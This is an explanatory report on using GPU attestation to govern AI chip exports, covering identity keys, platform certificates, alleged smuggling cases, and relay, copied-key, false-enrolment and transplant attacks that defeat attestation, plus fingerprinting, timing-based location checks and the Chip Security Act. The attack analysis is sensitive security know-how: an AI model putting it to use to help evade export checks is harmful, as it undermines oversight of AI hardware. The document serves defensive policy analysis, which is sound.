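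The lookup has to use the key, because anyone can copy a serial number from a sticker. The register also depends on honest reports. A reseller may not report a sale, and an owner could report a working GPU as scrapped and then sell it. Manufacturers could reduce false scrappage reports by recording a chip as retired only after receiving it back or seeing proof that it was destroyed.

A buyer that issues its own certificate for each chip, as in the Open Compute Project's draft specification, also gets a record of the delivery. SPDM 1.3 has a command for requesting a certificate, but the request doesn't prove which device sent it. The draft adds a request that the device signs, along with a fresh nonce, using a key the buyer already trusts.

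Such a certificate is a poor way to record retirement. If it covers a key that depends on firmware, reinstalling the old firmware brings the key back, so the owner needs a separate revocation list.

### Sensors that measure wear

Transistors slow down slightly with use, and a chip can measure this with two *ring oscillators*, loops of circuits that switch back and forth at a speed set by their transistors. One runs whenever the chip is on. The other stays off except during measurements, so it hardly ages. If their frequencies are *f*₁ and *f*₀, the wear is

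*w* = (*f*₀ − *f*₁) / *f*₀.

With *f*₀ at 500 MHz and *f*₁ at 490 MHz, *w* is 2 per cent. The two oscillators differ slightly even when new, so the method can miss brief use. Heat also speeds up ageing, so *w* does not translate directly into hours of use.

A fuse counter is simpler. A chip that sets one fuse after every 1,000 hours of operation would need 64 fuses to cover about seven years, and nobody could reset them. But firmware usually has to set the fuses, so altered firmware might stop the count.

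In either case, the reading helps a remote buyer only if the chip signs it. None of SPDM's eleven measurement types covers hours of use, so each manufacturer would have to define its own format.

### Certificates for a whole machine

A server can also arrive with a genuine motherboard and substituted parts. A *platform certificate* is a signed list of the parts in one machine, including details such as each part's manufacturer, model and serial number. It also identifies the machine's TPM, so a dealer cannot present the list from another machine.

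NIST tried this out with Dell, HP Inc., HPE, Intel, Seagate and others. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe a laboratory set-up with laptops, three servers and three Seagate hard drives. When a machine arrives, an administrator

1. obtains its platform certificate, from the machine or from the manufacturer's website,
2. checks the manufacturer's signature and that the certificate belongs to this machine,
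3. runs software that lists the parts present and compares them with the certificate, and
4. adds the machine to the organisation's inventory if everything matches.

The guide recommends keeping the machine on an isolated network until it passes. Other software then monitors it for changes while it is in use.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking an Intel-supported machine against another machine's parts list | Validation failed, as it should |
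| Checking it against the wrong platform certificate | Validation failed, as it should |
| Changing the virtual hardware of a virtual machine | The monitoring software detected the change |
| Removing a laptop's cover | The laptop locked until an administrator released it |

The first three tests simulated a swap. Diamond and colleagues report no test that replaced a physical part in a server, and say their analysis was not an attempt to break the system. Dell's tool is supposed to report any listed part that has been swapped or removed.

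For most parts, the software compared names and numbers without asking the part to sign anything. A counterfeit memory module that reported the expected model and serial number could therefore match the certificate. The Seagate drives were an exception, because each signed a challenge and a report of its firmware. The guide suggests using DICE and SPDM to extend such signing to other parts. Intel's tool read the processors, memory, power supplies, drives and network devices, among others, but GPUs are not on its list.

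A platform certificate also cannot reveal that a machine is second-hand if it still has its original parts.

Replacing a part during a legitimate repair also causes a mismatch. One solution is a *delta certificate*, which records an approved change. The machine's owner generally issues it, which works when the owner wants to detect tampering by others, but a deceptive owner could use one to approve its own swap. For Dell's servers, a Dell technician records the change and Dell signs the new list, so a regulator would have more reason to trust it.

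### Dummy servers shown to inspectors

The US requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and recent smuggling cases include two deceptions that attestation might have exposed. The more elaborate one is alleged in a March 2026 indictment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user. A logistics company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

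The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes.

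Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea does not prove the charges against the other two defendants. Fortune (2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and will stand trial in 2027. The third defendant was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

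If the allegations are true, a signed challenge would have exposed the replicas, because a non-working server cannot sign anything. The inspectors would not have had to test all 2,107. If a fraction *p* of the servers are dummies and an inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of missing every dummy is about

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If all the servers are dummies, one test is enough. If a tenth of them are, testing 29 servers reduces the chance of missing every dummy to less than 5 per cent. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, and the warehouse needs enough power to start them.

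A quicker test might challenge only the security chip beside the BMC, which can run while the rest of the server is off. That would expose a replica but not a real server with its GPUs removed. A better-prepared smuggler might also try to relay the challenge to the real machine in China.

### GPUs under another name

The second deception appears in a set of cases that prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes a complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. The complaint alleges that buyers obtained NVIDIA GPUs by falsely stating who would receive them, and that Gong's workers replaced the NVIDIA labels with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers allegedly described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

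A relabelled H100 still has NVIDIA's certificate and its original identity key, so a challenge would show that the label and the papers are false. But a customs officer would have to open the box, connect the GPU to a suitable machine and run the check. Attestation may be most useful here after a seizure, when investigators could use the GPUs' identities to trace the original buyers, if NVIDIA keeps a register of sales.

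The complaint against Gong is an accusation, and the announcement reports no conviction. In the same investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export GPUs worth at least $160 million.

### Genuine chips and false buyers

In other cases, the alleged lie was about the buyer or the destination.

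| Case | Alleged deception | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | A property company with no completed property deals acted as the buyer | Four people charged |
| Thailand route, March 2026 | Chips from a California hardware company would go to China through Thailand | Three people charged |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced the Florida charges, and EconoTimes describes the property company. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* covers the other charges. EconoTimes also reports on a Los Angeles case in which shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and the paperwork appeared valid when they left the United States.

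A challenge at the time of sale would not have exposed any of these deceptions, because the chips were genuine and nobody is alleged to have misdescribed the hardware to the seller. A register would have recorded the false buyer. To detect the diversion, somebody would have had to check the chips again after delivery, and a valid response would still not have shown which country they were in.

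## Substitution attacks on genuine device identities

Substitution attacks exploit the fact that a valid response proves only that some holder of the GPU's private key answered the challenge. The response does not prove which machine or country the GPU is in, whether the chip on the board in front of an inspector answered, or whether that chip does the server's work.

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) distinguishes two checks that a verifier could make. *Existence checking* establishes that a genuine security chip answered, and *residence checking* establishes that the chip is inside a particular device. Standard remote attestation does only existence checking.

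In 2008, Parno described the problem for the TPM in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* and called it a *cuckoo attack*. Malware on a user's computer forwards the user's attestation requests to a TPM in a machine that the attacker owns. The user receives a valid certificate and a report of approved software, and wrongly concludes that the infected computer is safe. *simTPM* (2019) credits Parno as the first to identify the attack.

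Parno wrote the user's reasoning in formal logic and traced the error to one rule:

CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*).

Under the faulty rule that Parno describes, a user believes computer *c* when it reports that it contains TPM *t*. The fix is to get this fact instead through a wire that leads directly to the TPM, or from a trusted person who knows which TPM is inside. A regulator who accepts an owner's word about which GPU is in which server is relying on the same rule.

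### Four ways to separate an identity from its machine

| Attack | What answers the challenge | Effect on a count of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | A genuine GPU in another machine | The total is right, but the location is wrong |
| Copied key | Any computer that has the key | A GPU that is elsewhere, or broken, still counts as present |
| False enrolment | Any computer with a wrongly certified key | The total includes GPUs that never existed |
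| Transplant | The genuine GPU, in an altered machine | The total is right, but the machine around the GPU is not the approved one |

Relaying is the easiest substitution attack, because the owner does not have to break into any chip. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent it, since the distant GPU signs the nonce. *PRA-TLS* (2026) attributes the problem to the verifier checking that evidence is authentic and its measurements correct, but not that it comes from the machine in the session. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which is about proving that a virtual machine runs in a particular data centre, lists six kinds of attack and treats relaying as the main threat.

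An owner who has copied a key needs neither the distant GPU nor a connection to it. Parno used this case to show that cutting off a computer's network access does not solve the problem, because malware that holds an extracted key can imitate the TPM by itself. An attacker can also use the copy on the original device. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes malware that saved a microcontroller's valid credentials once and reused them after every later restart, so the device kept passing attestation with altered firmware.

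False enrolment happens at the factory. In Caliptra's passive mode, factory equipment prompts each new chip to generate a certificate request, reads it through the debug port or the host chip, and passes it to the provisioning authority. The CHIPS Alliance warns that an adversary in the supply chain could submit a request of its own. Such requests normally carry a signature made with the new key, which shows that the sender has the key but not that the key is inside a chip. Caliptra 2.0 reduces the risk of false enrolment.

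The CHIPS Alliance adds that manufacturers have their own reasons to prevent false enrolment, because they rely on the same identities when customers return chips or use confidential computing. This offers some reassurance about the manufacturer, but much less about a bribed employee or a contractor on the production line. A false identity is also hard to remove, because the IDevID is permanent.

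A transplant is most damaging when the moved part relies on its host device for measurements. *simTPM* is a design for a TPM on a phone's SIM card. An attacker could plug the card into another device and feed it any series of measurements, which it would then sign. Moving a TPM fixed to a circuit board takes a sophisticated hardware attack. A server GPU is a replaceable module, but it measures its own firmware, so its report stays correct after a move. However, the report does not cover the new machine's BMC, main processor or network cards.

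### One missing GPU among eight

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows how software on a server checks its eight H100s, numbered 0 to 7, and four NVSwitches. The software generates one nonce for the GPUs and collects eight signed reports, then repeats the process for the switches with another nonce. Finally, it checks the topology, or how the parts are connected.

Suppose an owner has moved GPU 7 to an undeclared machine in another country. An inspector arrives at the original server, supplies a new nonce and asks for all eight reports. The owner's software gets seven from the GPUs still in the server and forwards the last request to GPU 7.

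| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and revocation status | Pass | GPU 7 is genuine, and nobody has reported its key stolen |
| Signature over the inspector's nonce | Pass | GPU 7 signs the nonce in the other machine |
| Firmware measurements | Pass | The other machine uses approved firmware |
| Eight different identity keys | Pass | Eight real GPUs have answered |
| Comparison with the list of GPUs delivered | Pass | The right GPU answered, though a stand-in would fail |
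| Number of GPUs that the server reports | Pass | The owner has altered the software that counts them |
| Signed list of connected GPUs from the switches, if they provide one | Fail | Only seven GPUs are connected |
| A job in which all eight GPUs exchange data at full speed | Fail | The network is too slow |
| A look inside the server | Fail | One socket is empty |

It is unclear whether NVIDIA's own topology check would catch the missing GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture* says the check confirms that the devices are securely connected in the expected configuration, but does not specify what data the check compares. The check would expose the relay if it used signed statements from the switches, but not if it relied on a list from the operating system, which the owner could edit.

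The speed test is harder to fake. An H100 can exchange data with the other GPUs in its server at up to 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, nine times what a 400-gigabit network card can carry. If GPU 7's data had to pass through such a card, it would slow down the other seven GPUs and the job would finish late.

But the owner could pass both the switch check and the speed test by moving the whole server and leaving a cheap computer in the declared building to forward every message. The server's eight GPUs and four switches would still be correctly connected to one another, and the switch check doesn't establish which building they are in. Of the checks in the table, only looking inside would then reveal the deception, although using signal timing to limit how far away the server could be might help.

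### A borrowed GPU attestation

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that a real service could accept a GPU attestation from the wrong machine. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. Earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. With an extracted key, they could sign a false report that a virtual machine was running under Intel's protection.

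They then attacked software that checks a protected virtual machine together with its NVIDIA GPU. They used an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer "as if it were our own". Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without any of the protection it implied.

The GPU's report was genuine but was not tied to the machine that presented it. The processor's report should have linked the two, but the researchers could forge that report, so they did not need to break the GPU or steal its key.

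One stolen key can endanger users of other machines. The IETF working draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes a *diversion attack*, in which someone who controls the network and has any one machine's attestation key redirects a customer's connection to that machine. The draft cites work by Chuang and colleagues as a practical example.

Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot fix the underlying weakness in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues note that, as defences, some cryptocurrency services are adopting checks that a machine is in a secure data centre and accepting only listed processors known to be in safe places. Such a list protects a customer from strangers, but it would help a regulator less, because the listed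 processors would be held by the owner the regulator wants to check.

### Joint reports from the processor and the GPU

*Composite attestation* combines evidence from a server's main processor and its GPUs into one result. In the service Intel (2026) describes, client software collects a report from the protected virtual machine and separate reports from up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the processor's report, normally passes the GPU reports to NVIDIA, and returns a single signed result. In Intel's sample, the GPUs share a nonce and each has its own identifier.

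A shared nonce shows that the GPUs answered the same request, but not that they are in the same server. Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a remote server, provided the GPU's driver runs there too. A valid composite result is therefore no evidence against a relay.

Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe a tighter combination for a network that rents computing power from anonymous owners. The virtual machine puts the GPUs' report inside its own. In simplified form, the result is

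*Q* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m* ‖ *R*),

where *k* is the processor's attestation key, *n* the verifier's nonce, *m* the measurement of the virtual machine and *R* the GPUs' signed report. Nobody can replace *R* afterwards without invalidating *Q*. If *m* matches approved software, the verifier also has reason to believe that this software obtained *R* in the proper way. An owner who has extracted *k*, however, can put any GPU's report inside a forged *Q*.

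The network repeats the check about every 72 minutes and ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first attested. This makes it harder to copy a virtual machine to another site. But an owner who controls the network at the declared address could forward traffic through it from somewhere else.

Comparing the contents of two reports can catch a careless relay. *Proof of Cloud* combines a processor's report with one from a TPM. Both contain measurements of how the machine started, and they usually disagree if the TPM is in another machine. An owner could avoid the mismatch by setting up both machines identically. A GPU's report also offers less to compare, because it mainly covers the GPU's own driver and firmware, which thousands of other GPUs share.

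Extra certificates can fail in the same way. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who presents a genuine report from a machine they have access to, together with a certificate chain that a trusted organisation has published for a different machine. Both are valid, and the verifier does not detect the mismatch. To prevent this, a regulator that endorsed GPUs at delivery would have to certify the same keys that sign their reports.

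### Keys tied to an encrypted link

A verifier can also require the attesting GPU to set up the encrypted link that carries the workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement. The links from processor to GPU and between GPUs are encrypted, and a GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestations has passed. A relay can forward the encrypted messages but cannot read them or give the workload to an unattested GPU.

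This is good protection for a customer who controls the software in the virtual machine, because the GPU that passed the check is also the one that receives the data. In the eight-GPU example, data for GPU 7 would have to travel abroad and back, which would be slow but would not break the encryption.

An encrypted session with a GPU helps a regulator less, because the owner decides what to send over the link. The owner could keep the session open with an idle GPU and do the real work on undeclared ones. An owner who can forge the processor's report can also control the other end of the link.

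### Challenging every GPU at once

If a regulator inspects one building on Monday and another on Tuesday, the owner could move GPUs overnight and show the same ones twice. The regulator can prevent this either by challenging the GPUs in both buildings at the same time or by recording their identity keys, since the same key should not appear at two sites.

Simultaneous challenges are more useful if each GPU must also finish an unpredictable computation by a deadline. Suppose an owner has copied the keys of 1,000 GPUs but has only 500 that work. An ordinary computer can easily sign 1,000 responses. But if each response also requires a job that takes one GPU 60 seconds, the 500 GPUs need 120 seconds to finish all 1,000 jobs, so a 70-second deadline exposes the shortage.

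However, the jobs could run anywhere, so the test measures only how much computing power the owner can call on, not where it is. An owner with 500 GPUs in the declared building and 500 abroad could pass by interrupting the work abroad for a minute.

### Seals and direct connections

The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes attestation from *custody*, a verifiable statement about who holds a machine and whether its hardware is intact. Seals on a server's case provide evidence of custody. A good seal would reveal that somebody had removed GPU 7 and make it harder to extract a key or transplant a part unnoticed.

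A seal does not stop a relay, because the inspector's messages still pass through software and cables that the owner controls. Plugging a cable into the server does not stop a relay either. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) explains that malware on the server can forward messages that arrive over the cable. One remedy is to give every root of trust its own direct port and have it respond only to messages that arrive there. This defeats malware, because the distant device would reject forwarded messages. A deceptive owner could still attach a forwarding device to the distant machine's port, so that machine would need a seal or a guard as well.

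Disconnecting the server from the network during an inspection is simpler. This exposes an ordinary relay unless the owner has hidden another connection, but it does not expose a copied key.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a more ambitious design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which puts a secure processor and tamper protection around the AI chip itself. If the design were strong enough, outsiders could rely on the chip to enforce rules wherever it was and would not need to check its location. This would work only if the protection could withstand a deceptive owner.

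### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

A verifier could also identify a GPU by its physical behaviour instead of a stored key. Tee and Happel (2026) developed a software-only test in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, an ICML workshop paper. The GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they succeed. Tiny manufacturing differences make that order vary from chip to chip.

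An attacker could easily record and replay a single fixed fingerprint, so the program starts from a number, called a *seed*, that changes the race. The regulator would measure each GPU with many seeds before sale and later use each seed only once.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running two seeds ten times each on every GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to match the other two.

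| Method | Correct matches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

These results are promising, but the test was very small. The second interval allows an error rate of 1.5 per cent, which would mean 150 wrong matches in a fleet of 10,000 GPUs. A larger fleet would also contain more near-identical fingerprints. The test matched each run to the closest of 24 registered GPUs, but a regulator would also have to detect unregistered ones. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

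Security is the larger uncertainty, because the method fails if an owner can simulate a GPU's race quickly enough, and nobody has yet tried hard to do so. If simulation proves infeasible, fingerprints would be a strong defence against copied keys, because a computer with a stolen key could not reproduce the race. They would not reveal a transplant, since the fingerprint moves with the chip. They also would not stop a relay to the registered GPU. GPU 7 could run the test abroad and send back the correct answer, so the regulator would still need a separate limit on distance.

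In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory and used the pattern as a fingerprint. One GPU's pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. They argue that combining the fingerprint with network timing closes the relay gap, because a stand-in near the expected location would have the wrong pattern. However, their identity test compared only two GPUs of different models, so its 100 per cent accuracy is little evidence that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They also acknowledge that an owner can refuse to run the test or cut the power.

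Registering enough seeds for weekly checks over five years, at eight runs per seed, would also occupy each GPU for about 100 minutes. If a GPU is already in use, the regulator would have to supervise its registration in person. Otherwise, the owner could register a different chip from the start.

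## What attestation could contribute to AI chip governance

Before a regulator can use attestation, it has to *enrol* each GPU by recording its identity key and its owner. If an enrolled GPU stops responding, the regulator cannot tell from signature checks whether it is broken, switched off, in storage or in another country. Signature checks also cannot reveal any GPUs that were never enrolled, because the regulator does not expect replies from them. How much each problem matters depends on the regulator's goal.

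### Finding diverted chips

Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought 10,000 GPUs and the regulator challenges all of them every month. If 9,700 respond this month, the regulator knows which 300 to ask about and can start an investigation without knowing where they are. A smuggler who had simply resold those GPUs would have no way to answer the challenges.

The company will probably say that the 300 GPUs failed. A failed GPU cannot answer an inspector's challenge, and a serial-number sticker is weak evidence of its identity. Requiring owners to return failed GPUs to the manufacturer would make this excuse much harder to use. But an owner who relayed challenges or copied keys would have no unresponsive GPUs to explain, so the regulator would also need evidence of the GPUs' location.

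### Requiring approved firmware

Attestation suits this aim best because it was designed to report firmware. The regulator would need to review the reference values itself, in case a government compelled the manufacturer to approve harmful firmware.

Attestation alone does not stop unapproved firmware from running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses firmware that would keep a chip working only while it had a current authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. For example, a regulator could check a GPU's attestation and then sign a 30-day licence. A GPU that stopped sending attestations would stop working within 30 days.

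Secure boot is the weak point. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could use a voltage glitch to load firmware that does not enforce the licence. The chip would also have to refuse signed firmware that predates the licence requirement.

### Limiting the size of a cluster

A regulator might allow a company to own many GPUs but not to use more than 1,000 of them in one training run. A GPU's report covers its own firmware but not the other GPUs it may be exchanging data with. Signed reports from the switches inside a server could help. However, large clusters connect servers through network cards, and those cards' measurements don't show which machines they communicate with.

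The limit would therefore have to be part of the hardware or firmware, and attestation could show that it was switched on. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed a *fixed set*, a group of GPUs that can exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with other GPUs. However, training over slow links is becoming easier. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers reported that their DiLoCo method, running across eight groups of chips, matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. A limit based on slow links would have to be strict enough to prevent this kind of training too.

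### Counting computation

If a regulator knows how many GPUs an owner has, it can calculate the most computation they could have done:

*C* ≤ *N* × *r* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of GPUs, *r* the top speed of each and *t* the time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. In 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, 1,000 of them can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so these GPUs could not have trained one in that month. After four months the calculation no longer rules it out.

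The same method bounds the uncertainty from silent GPUs. If 50 of the 1,000 are silent for ten days, the regulator can assume they ran at full speed and add 4.3 × 10²² operations, less than half a per cent of the threshold.

The calculation is much less useful for an owner with 10,000 GPUs, who could pass the threshold in 12 days. The regulator would then need to know whether the GPUs had worked on one large training run or thousands of small jobs. SPDM has no measurement type for completed operations, so something else has to record them and sign the record. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software to do this in a protected area of the main processor. But trust in that record would depend on the processor's attestation, which researchers have forged on both AMD and Intel processors.

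### Checking a treaty

Under a treaty, each government would have to rely on chips that the other side controls, and perhaps on a manufacturer in the other country. Attestation could let each side check the other's firmware and declared GPUs without seeing its AI models. Both sides would need to trust the certificates, the reference values and the process for approving updates. The treaty would also have to cover accelerators from other manufacturers, including Chinese ones, and those accelerators would need comparable identity keys.

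The greatest difficulty is that attestation cannot find a secret data centre full of chips that nobody enrolled. To find one, governments would need other evidence, such as production counts from chip factories, inspections or unexplained electricity use.

| Aim | If an enrolled GPU goes silent | If a GPU was never enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Finding diverted chips | The owner has to produce it or explain its absence | Only sales or production records can reveal it |
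| Requiring approved firmware | Its firmware is unknown, but an expiring licence would stop it | It can run any firmware that its secure boot accepts |
| Limiting cluster size | It may still be working in a cluster | It can enlarge a cluster unless enrolled GPUs refuse to connect to it |
| Counting computation | The regulator assumes that it worked at full speed | Its work is missing from the total |
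| Checking a treaty | The other side can demand an inspection | It may be in a secret data centre |

### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, can gather some evidence of a GPU's location by measuring how long the GPU takes to return a signed reply.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. They have to go both ways, so the distance *d* to whatever replied satisfies

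*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2,

where *d* is in kilometres and *t* is the total time in milliseconds. With a reply after 10 ms, *d* is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km.

For a landmark in Singapore, that would be enough to show that the reply did not come from mainland China, since even Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. But Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 2 ms to rule the mainland out.

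The result is only an upper limit on the GPU's distance. Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay, so a GPU in the next street might also take 10 ms to reply. An owner can make a GPU seem farther away by delaying its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so sending traffic through another country doesn't help. The landmark can remove most of the effect of busy networks by repeating the test and using the fastest reply. A cautious regulator would also allow for radio links, whose signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. This raises the distance limit for a 10 ms reply to 1,500 km.

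The time the GPU takes to sign is a bigger problem. If signing takes 40 ms, even a nearby GPU will reply too late to prove much about its location. Subtracting the 40 ms from the measured time would be unsafe, because an attacker with a copied key and a faster computer might sign in 1 ms and use the other 39 ms to hide up to 3,900 km of distance.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a solution called *distance bounding* in 1993. The device commits to secret random bits before the timed part. The landmark then sends its own random bits, and the device immediately combines them with its secret bits and returns the result. The device signs a record of the exchange afterwards, when speed no longer matters. This works for a GPU only if the secret bits stay inside the chip until the timed reply, because the owner could otherwise give them to a computer near the landmark.

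Timing can reveal a simple relay. If an owner forwards the challenge from the declared building to a GPU 3,000 km away, the round trip takes at least 30 ms longer. But the test only sets an upper limit on the distance to whatever device has the key. That device may be an ordinary computer with a copy of the key rather than the chip, unless physical fingerprints can expose the substitution. Even if the key has not been copied, a radius of 1,000 km can only support a claim about the chip's region, not its building.

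### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and described it as optional software that customers install themselves. A program on each server sends data about the GPUs' use, configuration and errors to an NVIDIA portal, where the customer can see its whole fleet. The software can read this data but cannot change how a GPU works. NVIDIA planned to publish the program's source code and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

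Reuters reported that month that the software could also estimate which country a GPU was in from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. It would come first to Blackwell GPUs, which have more attestation features than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. NVIDIA was still considering options for the older generations. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can already sign reports for confidential computing, but that alone does not give them the location feature.

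On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said that the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

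The figure shows that the software works at a useful scale, but the GPUs it counts are only a small part of NVIDIA's output. The company said in October 2025 that it had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in a year. The early users also chose to install the software, so they were probably not the customers most likely to smuggle.

The new requirement removes that choice for neoclouds, but in several of the smuggling cases the buyer was a trading company or a front with no cloud business. The monitoring program also runs on a server that the customer controls, and the customer can switch it off. The requirement's effect will therefore depend largely on what NVIDIA does when GPUs stop reporting, for instance whether it refuses further sales until the customer accounts for them.

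### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

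The original text left open which methods would count, as ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) shows. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a more detailed version for the annual defence bill. It would accept

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site,
- periodic attestations from a US-based company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for,
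- location checks in which a chip exchanges messages with a trusted landmark server, or
- other methods that give the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

In this list, an "attestation" is a company's statement about its stock, not a signed report from a device. An exporter could therefore comply without SPDM, DICE or any other cryptographic check, if the Commerce Department allowed it. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

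The amendment also sets these deadlines.

| Time after enactment | What has to happen | Date if the president signs on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress on the methods it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | It publishes proposed rules | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | It issues final rules and requires a security mechanism for exported chips | 31 December 2027 |
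| Two years | It completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2028 |
| Up to two years after that assessment | It may require the stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2030 |

The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A GPU that is already abroad and stays with its owner would not need a mechanism. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are main processors and chips that mostly route network traffic. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The first rules would therefore probably have to rely on the keys and security features that chips already have.

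The department could keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, but would not have to. Its assessment of stronger mechanisms must estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale, and that estimate would be valuable evidence if the department published it.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the March committee text doubled the original deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The March text required failed checks and signs of tampering to be reported to BIS. The June amendment says only that the rules may include this duty, which would make a missing report easier to ignore.

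By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measure needed to join the package, along with two other export-control bills. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the package and neither chamber had voted on it. The measure's final terms could differ from the June amendment.

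### The arguments in Washington and Beijing

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that export controls mean little if nobody checks where chips go after a sale. Brian Mast says the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Faisal reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

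The sponsors also present the bill as a way to sell more chips. According to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, the bill's text suggests that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. This argument is plausible for a buyer whose government already cooperates with US inspectors. It is less convincing if the checks are easy to defeat, because false confidence in them could lead to larger shipments to the wrong buyers.

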